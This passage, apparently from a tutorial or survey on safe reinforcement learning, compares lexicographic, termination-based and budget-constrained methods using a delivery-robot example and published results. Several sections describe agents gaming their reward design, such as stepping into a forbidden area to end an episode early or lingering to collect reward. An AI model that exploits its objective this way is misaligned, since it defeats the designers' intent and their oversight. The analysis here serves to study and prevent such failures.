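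This algorithm compares actions one by one, which is impractical for a robot arm with continuous movements. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, handle continuous actions by learning one subtask at a time. The actions within $\varepsilon$ of the best for the first subtask form its "action indifference space", and the second subtask may choose only from these. For two subtasks, the combined value of an action is

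$$Q(s,a) = \ln c(s,a) + Q_2(s,a)$$

where $c$ is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for any other. Since $\ln 1 = 0$ and the logarithm tends to minus infinity at 0, a forbidden action can never win. Unlike the two infinite costs in the yard, this always leaves a choice, because the best action for the first subtask is within $\varepsilon$ of itself.

Rietz and colleagues describe this as turning a lexicographic problem into one with a single reward. This conversion doesn't contradict the result on axioms, because minus infinity isn't a real number. The designer can't write the reward down in advance, because $c$ depends on values the agent has yet to learn. But the method lets designers reuse a subtask the robot has already learned, which Rietz and colleagues demonstrate on simulated robot control tasks.

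### Changing the whole policy at once

Policy-gradient methods don't need a table of actions. They represent the policy as a function with adjustable parameters $\theta$, usually a neural network, and repeatedly move the parameters in a direction that improves the expected return. For two objectives, the policy-gradient method of Skalse and colleagues solves

$$\max_{\theta} K_2(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad K_1(\theta) \ge k_1 - \tau$$

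where $K_1$ measures safety, $K_2$ measures task performance, and $k_1$ is the level of safety that the agent has reached. The algorithm maximises $K_2 + \lambda(K_1 - k_1 + \tau)$. The weight $\lambda$ rises when safety falls below $k_1 - \tau$ and drops towards zero when safety is above it.

The method trains on both objectives at the same time, but the learning rate for the task shrinks faster than the one for safety, so safety has nearly settled by the time the task has much influence. Skalse and colleagues prove that the combined method inherits the convergence guarantee of the algorithm it builds on. One version is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum, which small changes to the policy can't improve. Under strong assumptions about the networks, another is guaranteed to reach a global optimum, up to an error that disappears as the networks get wider. Neither guarantee covers safety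 violations during training.

Their experiments included *GridNav*, a large grid with a goal region and unsafe squares, where the environment moves the agent in a random direction with probability 0.1 at each step. A deep-learning version of the value-based method was the safest but earned no reward. If every path to the goal adds some risk of a random push into an unsafe square, a method that ranks safety first should give up the reward. The two policy-gradient versions were less safe but earned the most reward.

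In another experiment, a car had to cross a busy intersection. With every method, the car collided about as often as one acting at random, yet its reward for reaching the destination still increased. Skalse and colleagues say that their algorithms "fail gracefully" in such a case by optimising the second objective. That description is generous, because the car gets better at driving through the intersection without having learned to avoid collisions, and a designer who puts safety first would probably prefer it to stay where it was.

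Tercan and Prabhu limit the direction of each update instead of using an adjustable weight. The gradient of an objective is the direction in parameter space that increases it fastest. When the agent trains on a lower-ranked objective, the algorithm changes that objective's gradient so that the update doesn't harm the higher-ranked ones. It allows only directions within $90^\circ - \Delta$ of each higher-ranked objective's gradient. The limit is below $90^\circ$ because a step at exactly $90^\circ$ can still reduce the higher-ranked objective if its graph curves downwards. The allowed directions form a cone around each higher-ranked gradient, and the algorithm projects the lower-ranked gradient onto it. If the cones have no direction in common, training on the lower-ranked objective stops.

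Small enough steps provably improve the current objective without reducing the higher-ranked ones, until the algorithm gets stuck. The proof requires concave objectives, and the returns of a neural-network policy generally aren't concave.

The method did reasonably well on two mazes where Q-learning with thresholds fails. When avoiding bad tiles ranked first and speed second, 7 of 10 training runs found a policy with 90% success. When reaching the goal ranked first, 4 of 10 did. The safety-first maze doesn't test whether the method would learn to stay safe by doing nothing, because the top objective also included a reward of 1 for finishing. An agent that avoided every bad tile but never finished would have missed that reward.

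### Two recent systems

*LPPG-RL* (short for "lexicographically projected policy gradient") also projects gradients. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, look for the direction $d$ closest to the gradient $g_M$ of the lowest objective that doesn't reduce any objective to a first approximation:

$$\min_{d} \lVert d - g_M \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i^{\top} d \ge -\epsilon_i \text{ for every } i$$

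The tolerances $\epsilon_i$ are zero by default. If the safety gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the task gradient is $(-1, 1)$, the result is $(0, 1)$, which keeps the part of the task update that does not affect safety.

To find $d$, Qiu and colleagues use Dykstra's algorithm, an iterative method from the 1980s that projects onto one constraint after another. In a problem with one goal and two safety rules, it took 0.93 milliseconds, compared with 18.3 for the fastest general-purpose solver. The speedup shrinks as objectives are added. With 20 goals, Dykstra's algorithm took 22 milliseconds, compared with 87, and with 100 goals the two were about equally fast.

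The method also changes which objectives the agent trains on. At each update, the algorithm picks a number $N$ at random and works only on the top $N$ objectives. If no update direction helps, it switches to a smaller set of higher-priority objectives. Without this change, the agent can spend its early training near a low-priority goal and never learn much about the higher-priority ones.

Qiu and colleagues tested this on a square map with a start region, a goal and an obstacle between them. Staying on the map ranked first, avoiding the obstacle second and reaching the goal third. After a million training steps, the full LPPG-RL method completed all three subtasks. The methods of Skalse and colleagues and of Tercan and Prabhu, and LPPG-RL without the random choice of $N$, earned more reward for reaching the goal but ran into the obstacle. In a version with two goals, swapping their priorities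 made the agent switch sides, as it should.

Qiu and colleagues designed these maps, and each one had a safe route to the goal. The results are good evidence that the method learns a ranking more reliably on small navigation problems, but they don't show how it behaves when the safe choice is to stay put.

An agent that learns by trial and error may also break the rules many times before it learns to put safety first. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training on a fixed set of recorded runs. In the first phase, the policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on those that led to less cost than usual. Each action has weight $e^{-\beta A^c}$, where the cost advantage $A^c$ is the action's expected cost minus the usual cost in that state. With $\beta = 1$, an action whose expected cost is 2 less than usual counts about 7.4 times as much as one with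 the usual cost.

The second phase trains the same policy to increase reward. To keep it from forgetting what it learned about safety, the objective includes a penalty $\lambda$ on cost, which rises when the total cost $C$ is above a budget $\kappa$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \nu\,(C - \kappa)\}$$

Here $\nu$ sets the speed of adjustment. A version for several costs minimises them in order of importance, then maximises reward. A further constraint always keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the data, because estimates for unfamiliar actions are unreliable. If the data contain little safe behaviour, this constraint also limits how safe the policy can become.

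Yang and colleagues report that LexiSafe has fewer violations and better task performance than other constrained methods that learn from recorded data. Despite its name, LexiSafe doesn't enforce a strict ranking, because its second phase accepts every policy within the budget, however much safer another might be. In the yard with undiscounted costs, $\kappa = 0$ gives Ledge, but $\kappa = 1$ gives Detour, which breaks the rule on every run.

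### What a tolerance does

With no tolerance, an agent that estimates risk from experience often chooses by chance. For example, a robot might have a choice of two ledges that each lead to a violation in 1% of runs, but it delivers 80% of parcels using the first and 20% using the second. The ledges are equally safe, so the robot should choose the first. But after 1,000 trial runs on each, the number of violations will probably differ by a few. If the robot takes the ledge with fewer recorded violations, it will choose the one with the 20% delivery rate about 45% of the time.

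A tolerance of 0.01 reduces this error to about 1%. But under that tolerance, a ledge with a 2% risk counts as equal to one with a 1% risk, so the robot will double its risk of a violation to deliver one more parcel in a thousand. More runs allow a smaller tolerance, though halving the noise takes four times as many.

Skalse and colleagues warn that shrinking the tolerance during training can fail if it shrinks faster than the estimates improve. Two equally safe actions then appear to differ in safety for long enough that the algorithm excludes one of them when it learns the lower-priority objectives. Skalse and colleagues expect a slow enough decrease to work in practice, but haven't proved it.

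LPPG-RL has a similar difficulty because its default tolerance of zero applies to estimated gradients, not true ones. Qiu and colleagues found that early estimates, based on only a few areas of the map, could make a harmful direction look acceptable. A tolerance of zero therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will strictly follow the ranking.

Tolerances can also make the ranking inconsistent. Suppose the robot treats policies as equally safe if their expected violations differ by at most 2, and then compares goal probability and steps. Direct beats Detour because their violations differ by 2, both always arrive and Direct is faster. Detour beats Ledge because their violations differ by 1 and Detour arrives more often. But Ledge beats Direct because it has 3 fewer violations. These preferences form a cycle, which violates Transitivity, an axiom that a strict safety-first ranking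 satisfies.

Skalse and colleagues avoid the circle by comparing every option with the safest one. With a tolerance of 2, the robot excludes Direct and takes Detour. If the owner closes the ledge and forbids waiting, Detour becomes the safest remaining policy, with 1 violation. Direct is now within the tolerance, and the robot takes it because it is faster. The robot's violations rise from 1 to 3, even though the owner removed only options it wasn't using.

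### The arguments for and against

A designer who ranks safety first doesn't have to know how safe the agent can be. Someone who has never noticed the ledge might allow one violation per run, and a robot that maximises goal probability within that limit would take the detour. The safety-first robot finds the ledge without being told about it. Skalse and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer a ranking when nobody knows in advance what level of safety is possible.

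A strict ranking also prevents a large reward from outweighing a safety violation. If violations carry finite penalties, a large enough penalty for failing the task moves the robot from the ledge to the detour. Under the safety-first ranking, even a task-failure penalty of a billion has no effect. This matters when someone else may add rewards later, or when a violation could not be undone. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest that the top objective could be to keep an AI system inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can affect.

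One objection to this ranking is that it gives the task no weight against even the smallest risk. Most real actions carry some risk, and two policies rarely carry exactly the same amount, so safety alone almost always decides which policy is chosen. A robot will wait if waiting is slightly safer than acting, and if acting is safer, it may take a thousand-step route to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of a violation. Shakerinava and colleagues themselves say that lexicographic objectives are only appropriate when the aims can't be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

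The paper's comparison of methods doesn't test how much task completion is lost by ranking safety first. In its diagram, an agent has to reach a target by either a short path through an unsafe region or a longer path around it. The lexicographic method picks the longer path, which seems clearly right. But the agent always reaches the target and a path without risk exists, so the safer choice adds only a little distance.

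A designer can discourage inaction by adding a completion reward to the top objective, as Tercan and Prabhu did in their maze. Suppose that in the yard each violation subtracts 1 from that objective and each delivery adds $b$. With the ledge closed, the robot stops waiting and takes the detour once $b$ is above 1. With the ledge open, Ledge scores $0.8b$ and Detour scores $b - 1$, so the robot switches to the detour once $b$ is above 5. Enough deliveries can now outweigh a violation in the top objective, so the designer is again choosing a finite penalty.

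## Ending the episode at a violation

Most of the objectives so far let the robot continue after it breaks the rule. A designer can instead end the run at the robot's first step into the closed part. The objective then has a termination cost $K$ in place of the violation cost $w$.

Ending the episode at a violation is easy to program, since simulators already have a way to end an episode. But Direct and Detour both break the rule on the way to the door, so neither reaches it now, and only Ledge can still deliver a parcel.

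Suppose the failure cost $F$ is 30. It applies when the robot gives up or gets stuck, but not when a violation ends the run, because the designer thinks of $K$ as the penalty for the violation.

| Policy | How the run ends | Goal probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | The robot gives up | 0 | 30 |
| Direct | Violation on step 1 | 0 | $1 + K$ |
| Detour | Violation on step 5 | 0 | $5 + K$ |
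| Ledge | At the door, or stuck | 0.8 | 12 |

The robot takes the ledge when $K$ is above 11. Below 11 it takes Direct, even though Direct no longer reaches the goal, because ending the run by stepping into the closed part loses the least reward. This policy is optimal, though someone who looked only at the violation count would probably conclude that the robot needed more training.

If the owner closes the ledge, the robot breaks the rule at once when $K$ is below 29 and gives up when $K$ is above 29. No value of $K$ makes it deliver the parcel. Without termination, a robot with the same failure cost would deliver every parcel if $w$ were below 20, because Detour would cost $10 + w$.

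The obvious fix is to also apply $F$ to runs that end in a violation. Direct then costs $31 + K$, which is more than Wait for any nonnegative $K$. But this works only because the robot can give up without adding to its cost. In many simulators it can't, and an idle robot must stand still until time runs out. With a limit of 100 steps and the ledge closed, standing still costs $100 + 30 = 130$, so the robot breaks the rule for any $K$ below 99. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the threshold is 999. A designer who extends the time limit to give the robot a better chance of finding the door may therefore teach it to break the rule.

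### The early-terminated MDP

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, turn termination into a general method for constrained problems. They start from a constrained MDP with a fixed number of steps $H$ and a budget, here $d$, on the total cost. Their early-terminated version, the ET-MDP, has no constraint. Instead, it keeps a running total $b_t$ of the costs so far, and when the total goes over the budget, the agent moves to an extra state that it can never leave. The reward becomes

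$$r'(s_t, b_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} r(s_t, a_t) & \text{if } b_t \le d \\ r_e & \text{if } b_t > d \end{cases}$$

where $r_e$ is the termination reward. In the yard, $d = 0$ and $r_e = -K$.

The ET-MDP is attractive because any ordinary training algorithm can work on it. Proposition 1 in the paper states that if $r_e$ is low enough, the best policy for the ET-MDP is also the best policy for the original constrained problem.

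The proof is short and assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. Let $\Pi_d$ be the set of policies that stay within the budget. Termination never happens to them, so they earn the same in both problems. A policy outside $\Pi_d$ earns its ordinary rewards up to the step $h_\pi$ on which it goes over budget, and then $r_e$. The best achievable total is therefore

$$\max\Big\{\max_{\pi \in \Pi_d} \sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t,\;\; \max_{\pi \notin \Pi_d} \Big[\sum_{t=1}^{h_\pi} r_t + r_e\Big]\Big\}$$

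Lowering $r_e$ reduces the right-hand term but does not change the left-hand term. Once $r_e$ is low enough, the left-hand term is larger and the best policy stays within the budget.

Sun and colleagues don't give a value for "low enough", but it follows from the formula. The termination reward must be below the best total a policy can earn within the budget, minus the best total any other policy can collect before its run ends. The thresholds for $K$ are therefore $-12 - (-1) = -11$ with the ledge open and $-30 - (-1) = -29$ with it closed.

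The result depends on outcomes being certain. In the windy yard, where the ledge leads to a violation once in a million runs, Wait is the only policy that never breaks the rule. But the expected total penalty for Ledge is about $12 + K/1{,}000{,}000$, so the robot keeps taking the ledge until $K$ reaches about 18 million.

Applying the budget to the running total also limits each run rather than the average. The mixture that uses Direct in one run out of three and Wait in the others meets an average budget of 1, but the ET-MDP with $d = 1$ ends each Direct run at the second violation.

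### When every policy breaks the rule

The left-hand term in the proof is a maximum over policies that stay within the budget. If there aren't any, the term disappears, and what remains is

$$\max_{\pi} \Big[\sum_{t=1}^{h_\pi} r_t\Big] + r_e$$

Every policy now receives $r_e$, so the size of $r_e$ doesn't affect which policy the agent chooses. The agent collects as much reward as it can before the episode ends.

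In the yard, this happens if the owner closes the ledge and also forbids waiting. Direct costs $1 + K$ and Detour costs $5 + K$, so the robot takes Direct and breaks the rule on its first step, whether $K$ is 10 or 10 billion. If the designer gave the robot a reward of 1 for each step instead of a cost of 1, Direct would earn $1 - K$ and Detour $5 - K$. The robot would take Detour, also for every $K$, and put the violation off until step 5. It wouldn't deliver the parcel in either case. (The definition above would pay $r_e$ on every step after the violation, while the proof and the published algorithm pay it once. If the designer follows the definition, a lower $r_e$ does give the robot a reason to delay.)

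Even when some policy obeys the rule, the proposition doesn't guarantee task completion, because that policy may not finish the task. With the ledge closed and $K$ above 29, the ET-MDP correctly gives the constrained problem's solution, which is to wait.

A larger budget can help here. With $F = 30$ and $d = 1$, Detour's single violation doesn't end the run, so Detour reaches the door at a cost of 10, which beats Ledge's 12. Direct now ends on its second step and costs $2 + K$, so the robot still breaks the rule deliberately if $K$ is below 8. Closing the ledge makes no difference, because Detour still reaches the door.

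The robot has to know how much of its budget is left to use it well, and Sun and colleagues note that its input should include both the remaining budget and the remaining time. In most of their experiments, they avoid needing these inputs by setting the budget to zero and ending the run at the first cost. Their appendix gives a counterexample to this shortcut, in which an agent starts inside a rectangle whose border is a restricted region and has a budget of 1, enough to cross the border once. If the first cost ends the run, the agent never gets outside and never learns how to behave there. They recommend the full version with the running total for such problems. They say the shortcut suits tasks that an agent can finish without entering any costly region, which excludes the yard with the ledge closed.

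### Mazes, and what the agent never sees

The main test of a strict rule was a square maze, 16 units wide, with lava in it. The agent started in the centre and had 32 steps to reach a target on the right-hand edge. It received 30 for each step on the target and −0.1 for every other step, and touching lava ended the run with a reward of −10. This penalty is enough to prevent deliberate violations, because an agent that avoids the lava but never reaches the target loses only 3.2 over the whole run.

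| Method | Successes, easy maze | Successes, hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, a standard training algorithm | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| PPO with an adjustable penalty | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| ET-MDP with context TD3 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Ten attempts per cell is a small sample, but the gap is large. However, every maze had a route around the lava, so the mazes test how well the agent finds a safe solution, not what it does when none exists.

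"Context" in the last row refers to a remedy for what Sun and colleagues call limited state visitation. An agent whose episodes keep ending near its starting point sees little of the maze. In a demonstration with random movements, the agent covered far less ground when lava ended the run than when it could walk through the lava. The problem is worse in the yard, where a robot that tries Direct gets one step in and never discovers the door at the other end.

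The remedy comes from meta-learning, in which an agent practises on many tasks to adapt quickly to new ones. Sun and colleagues treat each starting state as a separate task. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, summarises the last few states, actions and rewards. The agent uses this summary to choose actions and estimate their value. With a fixed starting point, the agent that used the summary did much better than plain TD3. The method helps the agent generalise from what it has seen, but it gives the robot in the yard no information about a door that no run has reached.

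The tasks with a cost budget were two Safety Gym navigation problems, with budgets of 25 and 50, and a game in which the agent gathers apples and may hit an average of one bomb every ten games. The method ended every episode at the first cost and achieved the best combination of high reward and low cost on all three tasks. On the car navigation task, it even earned more reward than the less strict version that tracked the budget. Presumably the simpler rule was easier to learn, and the hazards were far enough apart that its strictness did not matter.

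Lowering the termination reward $r_e$ made the agent more cautious, with lower costs and less reward. In theory, lowering $r_e$ further has no effect once it is low enough. But as with the penalties that Thomas and colleagues set by hand, a larger penalty makes an agent explore more cautiously while it is still learning.

Termination helps most when the agent can learn nothing useful after the violation. Sun and colleagues also trained simulated walking robots without the usual bonus for staying upright. Each version of TD3 learned to walk only when a fall ended the run. Otherwise, a fallen robot can spend the rest of the run thrashing on the floor, which doesn't teach it to walk.

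They also offer a proof that the ET-MDP is quicker to learn. If $|S|$ is the number of states and $|S_c|$ the number of forbidden ones, the reward lost during learning falls in the worst case by a factor of at least

$$\frac{|S|}{|S| - |S_c| + 1}$$

With 40 forbidden states out of 100, this is $100/61$, or about 1.6. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the worst case for ordinary algorithms comes from a problem whose constraint is so loose that every policy satisfies it, so the proof doesn't show that a problem with 40 forbidden states is that much harder without termination.

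### Why the sign of the reward matters

The robot in the yard has an incentive to end the episode early because it receives a negative reward at every step, but if that reward were positive, it would have a reason to prolong the episode.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove this for an idealised agent that knows its environment exactly. They define death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and takes no more actions, and show that dying is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever. If all rewards are non-negative and some action has a value above zero, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

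When a violation ends the episode, adding the same constant to every reward can change the best policy. Designers can easily overlook this because adding a constant usually has no such effect. If rewards are between 0 and 1, ending the episode is the worst outcome for the agent, because it receives 0 from then on. Subtracting 1 from each reward makes ending the episode the best outcome, because the rewards before the end are now between -1 and 0 while the reward afterward is still 0.

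Martin and colleagues suggest that this could work as a safety device. An AI system with negative rewards would have a reason to shut itself down once it became capable enough to do so, and nobody would have to specify in advance what counts as dangerous. They also point out that such a system would itself be dangerous. The quickest way for it to stop may be to do what the designer was trying to prevent, as when the robot steps into the closed part to end its run.

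When a violation ends the episode, an agent that has to learn within that episode whether its environment is dangerous gets misleading evidence. Each risky step it survives makes a safe environment look more likely, and the episode ends before it can learn from a violation, the one event that would show the danger. A training program doesn't have this problem, because it keeps a record of the runs that ended in a violation and uses that record in the next run.

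When a violation ends the episode, algorithms such as Q-learning still need a value for the state after the end, and the usual code sets it to 0. With a reward of −1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, continuing forever is worth −100, so ending the episode with a violation looks better than continuing. If the reward is 1 per step instead, continuing forever is worth 100, and ending the episode looks worse.

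Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, measured the effect on a simulated double pendulum that an agent has to balance upright, using offsets to make the rewards either always positive or always negative. In one simulator, the usual code, which gives the terminal state a value of 0, scored about 8,660 with positive rewards and 36 with negative ones. Kobayashi's alternative replaces the 0 with a value below the agent's own estimate for carrying on, and scored about 9,360 and 8,130. On an arm-reaching task with negative rewards, however, one of the two algorithms did worse with the alternative (−11.4 against −8.6).

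Negative step rewards often make sense when reaching the goal is the only way to end a run, because they make the agent hurry. They cause problems when the run can also end another way. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) studied agents that learn from recordings of an expert. A second network, the discriminator, estimates how expert-like each action is, and its score becomes the reward. Some versions of this reward are always positive and others always negative.

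Suppose an agent receives $R$ for each expert-like action and 0 for any other, and has one step left before it finishes the task. Finishing earns a final $R$. Alternately making a wrong move and an expert-like one forever earns

$$\gamma R + \gamma^3 R + \gamma^5 R + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} R$$

This is more than $R$ whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.618. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it is about $4.7R$, so the agent lingers in front of the goal. Always-negative rewards stop the lingering, and in an empty room the agent learned to reach the goal even when the discriminator gave it no information. In rooms where lava or the wrong door also ended the episode, agents with negative rewards settled on inferior policies. Jena and colleagues propose a reward that can be positive or negative, so that by default it favors neither lingering nor ending the episode early.

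Sometimes the designer hasn't chosen the reward's sign, and the software determines it instead. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tests for this. The agent can move between two states for ten steps or leave for a third state, which ends the episode. In one test every reward is 1, so it should stay, and in the other every reward is −1, so it should leave as soon as possible. Of three implementations of the same imitation method, two matched the expert when staying was right and did worse than random when leaving was right, while the third did the opposite. An engineer who ran only one of the tests could easily have mistaken an implementation's bias toward staying or leaving for successful learning.

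### Ending the run with some probability

A run doesn't have to end at every violation. In the model of Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, an outside observer, such as the passenger in a self-driving car, becomes more likely to stop the agent as its bad behaviour adds up. If $x$ is the total cost so far, the probability of a stop at each step is

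$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x - b)}}$$

where $b$ describes the observer's patience. With $b = 4$, the probability is 1.8% for perfect behaviour, 27% at a total cost of 3 and 73% at a total of 5. The agent isn't told the costs and has to infer them from when the observer stops it and when it doesn't. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are 0 after a stop, so the agent has a reason to keep the passenger happy.

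Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT* (short for "constraints as terminations"), use a probability that depends on how badly the agent is breaking the rules at the current step. For each constraint $i$, let $c_i^+$ be the size of the violation, or 0 if there isn't one. The termination probability is

$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i^{\max} \cdot \min\Big(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\, 1\Big)$$

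where $c_i^{\max}$ is a moving average of the worst recent violations of that constraint, and $p_i^{\max}$ is a ceiling that the designer sets. If a motor exceeds its torque limit by 1 newton metre when the worst recent excess is 2, and the ceiling is 0.25, then $\delta = 0.125$. As the robot improves and the worst excess falls to 1, the same violation gives 0.25, so the standard becomes stricter during training. Because the formula takes the largest value and doesn't add them up, a robot that is already breaking one rule badly can break another slightly at no extra cost.

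The agent then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \Big(\prod_{t'=0}^{t} \gamma\,(1 - \delta_{t'})\Big)\, r_t\right]$$

Each violation multiplies the current reward and all later ones by $1 - \delta$. Rewards must not be negative, or the agent would gain by shrinking them.

For the yard, let the door be worth 100, drop the step costs and set $\gamma = 1$. Ledge is worth 80.

| $\delta$ per violation | Direct | Detour | Ledge | Robot takes |
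|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 85.7 | 95 | 80 | Detour |
| 0.25 | 42.2 | 75 | 80 | Ledge |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 80 | Ledge |

The robot switches from Detour to Ledge at $\delta = 0.2$. If the owner closes the ledge, the robot takes Detour for any $\delta$ below 1, even 0.99, because 1% of a delivery is still better than nothing. Under immediate termination, by contrast, no $K$ could make the robot finish. Once the robot has delivered the parcel, it has no reward left to lose, so it can drive home through the closed part without penalty unless the designer adds a reward for something later.

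### Cutting rewards without resetting the simulator

Ending an episode can mean two things. The simulator can put the robot back at the start, or the training algorithm can stop counting later rewards while the simulation continues. The published algorithm of Sun and colleagues does both at a violation. Chane-Sane and colleagues only scale down the rewards, and they stress that their terminations are "not environment resets". The simulated robot keeps walking, and the algorithm uses $\delta$ directly as a weight instead of randomly deciding whether to terminate.

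A robot on Direct commits violations on steps 1, 2 and 3. If the simulator resets it at the first violation, it never experiences the later steps. If the simulation continues but $\delta = 1$, the robot reaches the door and learns that step 4 is worth 100. However, steps 1 to 3 are all worth 0 whatever it does, so it doesn't learn to prefer leaving the closed part. With $\delta = 0.25$, steps 1, 2 and 3 are worth 42, 56 and 75. The robot can learn to leave because the value rises towards the exit.

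At the start of training, a walking robot breaks some limit almost all the time, so it needs violations to end the episode with some probability rather than always. Chane-Sane and colleagues trained Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, with more than 60 constraint terms. They set the maximum probability to 1 for collisions of the body or knees and for hard footfalls. For the other constraints, such as limits on torque and joint speed, they raised the maximum from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

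In simulation on flat ground, this earned an average reward of 683 and exceeded a torque limit 0.5% of the time. A more complicated method with penalties earned 593 and exceeded it 8% of the time. A version with $\delta = 1$ for any violation, modelled on the ET-MDP, earned 0, as did one that kept the graded formula but set every ceiling to 1. Those two versions differed from the successful one only in how they set $\delta$, so extra resets can't have caused the failure. The likely reason, as Chane-Sane and colleagues also suggest, is that the untrained robot was always violating some constraint, so it received no reward to learn from.

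### Stairs, platforms and conflicting rules

The trained policies then ran on the real robot, which had to climb stairs forwards and sideways, walk up a slope and get onto a platform about as high as its body. Each figure comes from four training runs, with ten attempts per obstacle.

| Version | Success, sideways stairs | Success, platform | Success, all obstacles | Time over a torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
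| Speed as a reward | 42.5% | 77.5% | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Speed as a constraint | 85.0% | 85.0% | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| Style rules always on | 40.0% | 17.5% | 34.4% | 3.7% |

The robot's task was to move at a commanded speed. When matching that speed earned a reward, the robot often would not go over the stairs sideways. When missing the speed counted as a violation, so that standing still also reduced its future rewards, it succeeded twice as often there, but it exceeded a torque limit 1.8% of the time instead of 0.3%. Chane-Sane and colleagues think this version was more likely to try unsafe movements during training. The algorithm was the same, and the designer changed the balance between task and safety only by making the commanded speed a constraint instead of a reward.

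One style rule required the robot to keep its body level, which it can't do while climbing a platform. The two successful versions avoided this conflict because the designers had switched the style rules off on rough ground. When the rules stayed on everywhere, the robot failed most of its climbs and exceeded the torque limits more often. Graded termination therefore didn't resolve a direct conflict well by itself, and someone had to notice the conflict and decide which rule to relax.

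Stępień, Kourdis and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors*, used the same method to make robots tread more gently. Their policies learned by imitating sample motions, then had to walk to a target and touch it with a hand or foot. The constraint limited the force on each leg. Its ceiling rose from 0 to 0.1 for the simulated humanoid H1 and from 0 to 0.2 for Solo-12.

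In all six simulated comparisons, the constraint reduced the time over the force limit. With the basic imitation method, that time dropped from 0.72% to 0.02% on H1 and from 0.66% to 0.04% on Solo-12. The effect on the task was mixed. H1's hand ended up closer to the target with one imitation method (11.5 cm away instead of 14.4 cm) and further away with another (10.2 cm instead of 7.5 cm). With the basic method, H1 fell over in 14 of 4,096 runs, compared with 1 without the constraint, although Stępień and colleagues saw no clear pattern in the falls overall. These figures come from the best of five training runs, so a typical training run may have done worse.

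On the real Solo-12, the basic policy without the constraint jumped as it reached for the target. The jumps sometimes triggered a fault in the motor drivers and shut the robot down, and the researchers repeated those trials. With the constraint, the robot moved more gently, but its foot was 9.0 cm from the target on average instead of 7.3 cm. With the other imitation method, the error was 5.6 cm with or without the constraint.

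## Violation budgets that cannot be met

A designer who doesn't want to put a price on violations, or to end the run at the first one, can set a budget instead. In a constrained MDP, the robot maximises its goal probability while keeping its expected number of violations at or below a limit $d$. With $d = 0.5$ in the yard, the best policy picks Detour in half of all runs and Ledge in the other half:

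$$\text{violations} = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5, \qquad \text{goal probability} = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$$

No policy within this budget can reach the goal with probability above 0.9. The goal probability is at most $0.8 + 0.2v$, where $v$ is the probability of at least one violation in a run, and $v$ can't be above 0.5 here.

Suppose the customer now requires a goal probability of at least 0.95. Then $0.8 + 0.2v \ge 0.95$, so $v$ must be at least 0.75, and the robot averages at least 0.75 violations per run. With a budget of 0.5, the problem is infeasible.

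| Budget $d$ | Best goal probability | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | Ledge every time |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | Detour in half of the runs, otherwise Ledge |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | Detour in three runs out of four, otherwise Ledge |
| 1 | 1 | Detour every time |

A robot that couldn't randomise would have to take the ledge every time at $d = 0.5$, leaving the whole budget unused. The robot can also randomise during the run instead of tossing its coin at the start. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) combines two policies state by state, weighting each policy's actions by how often it takes them in that state. The expected reward and cost of the combined policy are then exact weighted averages of those of the original two.

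### Single runs under an average budget

An average budget lets single runs exceed it, as the half-and-half robot does whenever it takes the detour. Trained agents do this too. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a double pendulum in a simulator where better balancing meant a higher safety cost. Two standard constrained methods met the budget on average, but they prioritized the task from some starting positions and safety from others, so the safety cost varied widely between runs.

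The size of budget overruns matters as well as their frequency. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, on a simulated ant robot, the A-Lag method went over budget in 18.4% of episodes and Safe AD in 35.6%. But A-Lag's overruns averaged about 12 and Safe AD's about 6, so the average excess per episode was about 2.2 for both. A-Lag's penalty on cost had made overruns less frequent (down from 21.0%) but larger, and the average excess rose from 1.56 to 2.23.

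### How Lagrangian training works

The usual way to train within a budget is to turn the constraint into a penalty and let the program adjust its size. The penalty per violation is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, and the policy maximises

$$V_r^{\pi} - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

In each training cycle, the agent runs its current policy and records rewards and costs. It then updates two networks, which Bista calls a reward critic and a cost critic, that estimate future reward and cost from a given state. Next, it changes the policy to increase the expression above. Finally, it adjusts the multiplier by the rule that LexiSafe uses for its penalty, adding $\eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate, and keeping the result at or above 0. The multiplier rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under.

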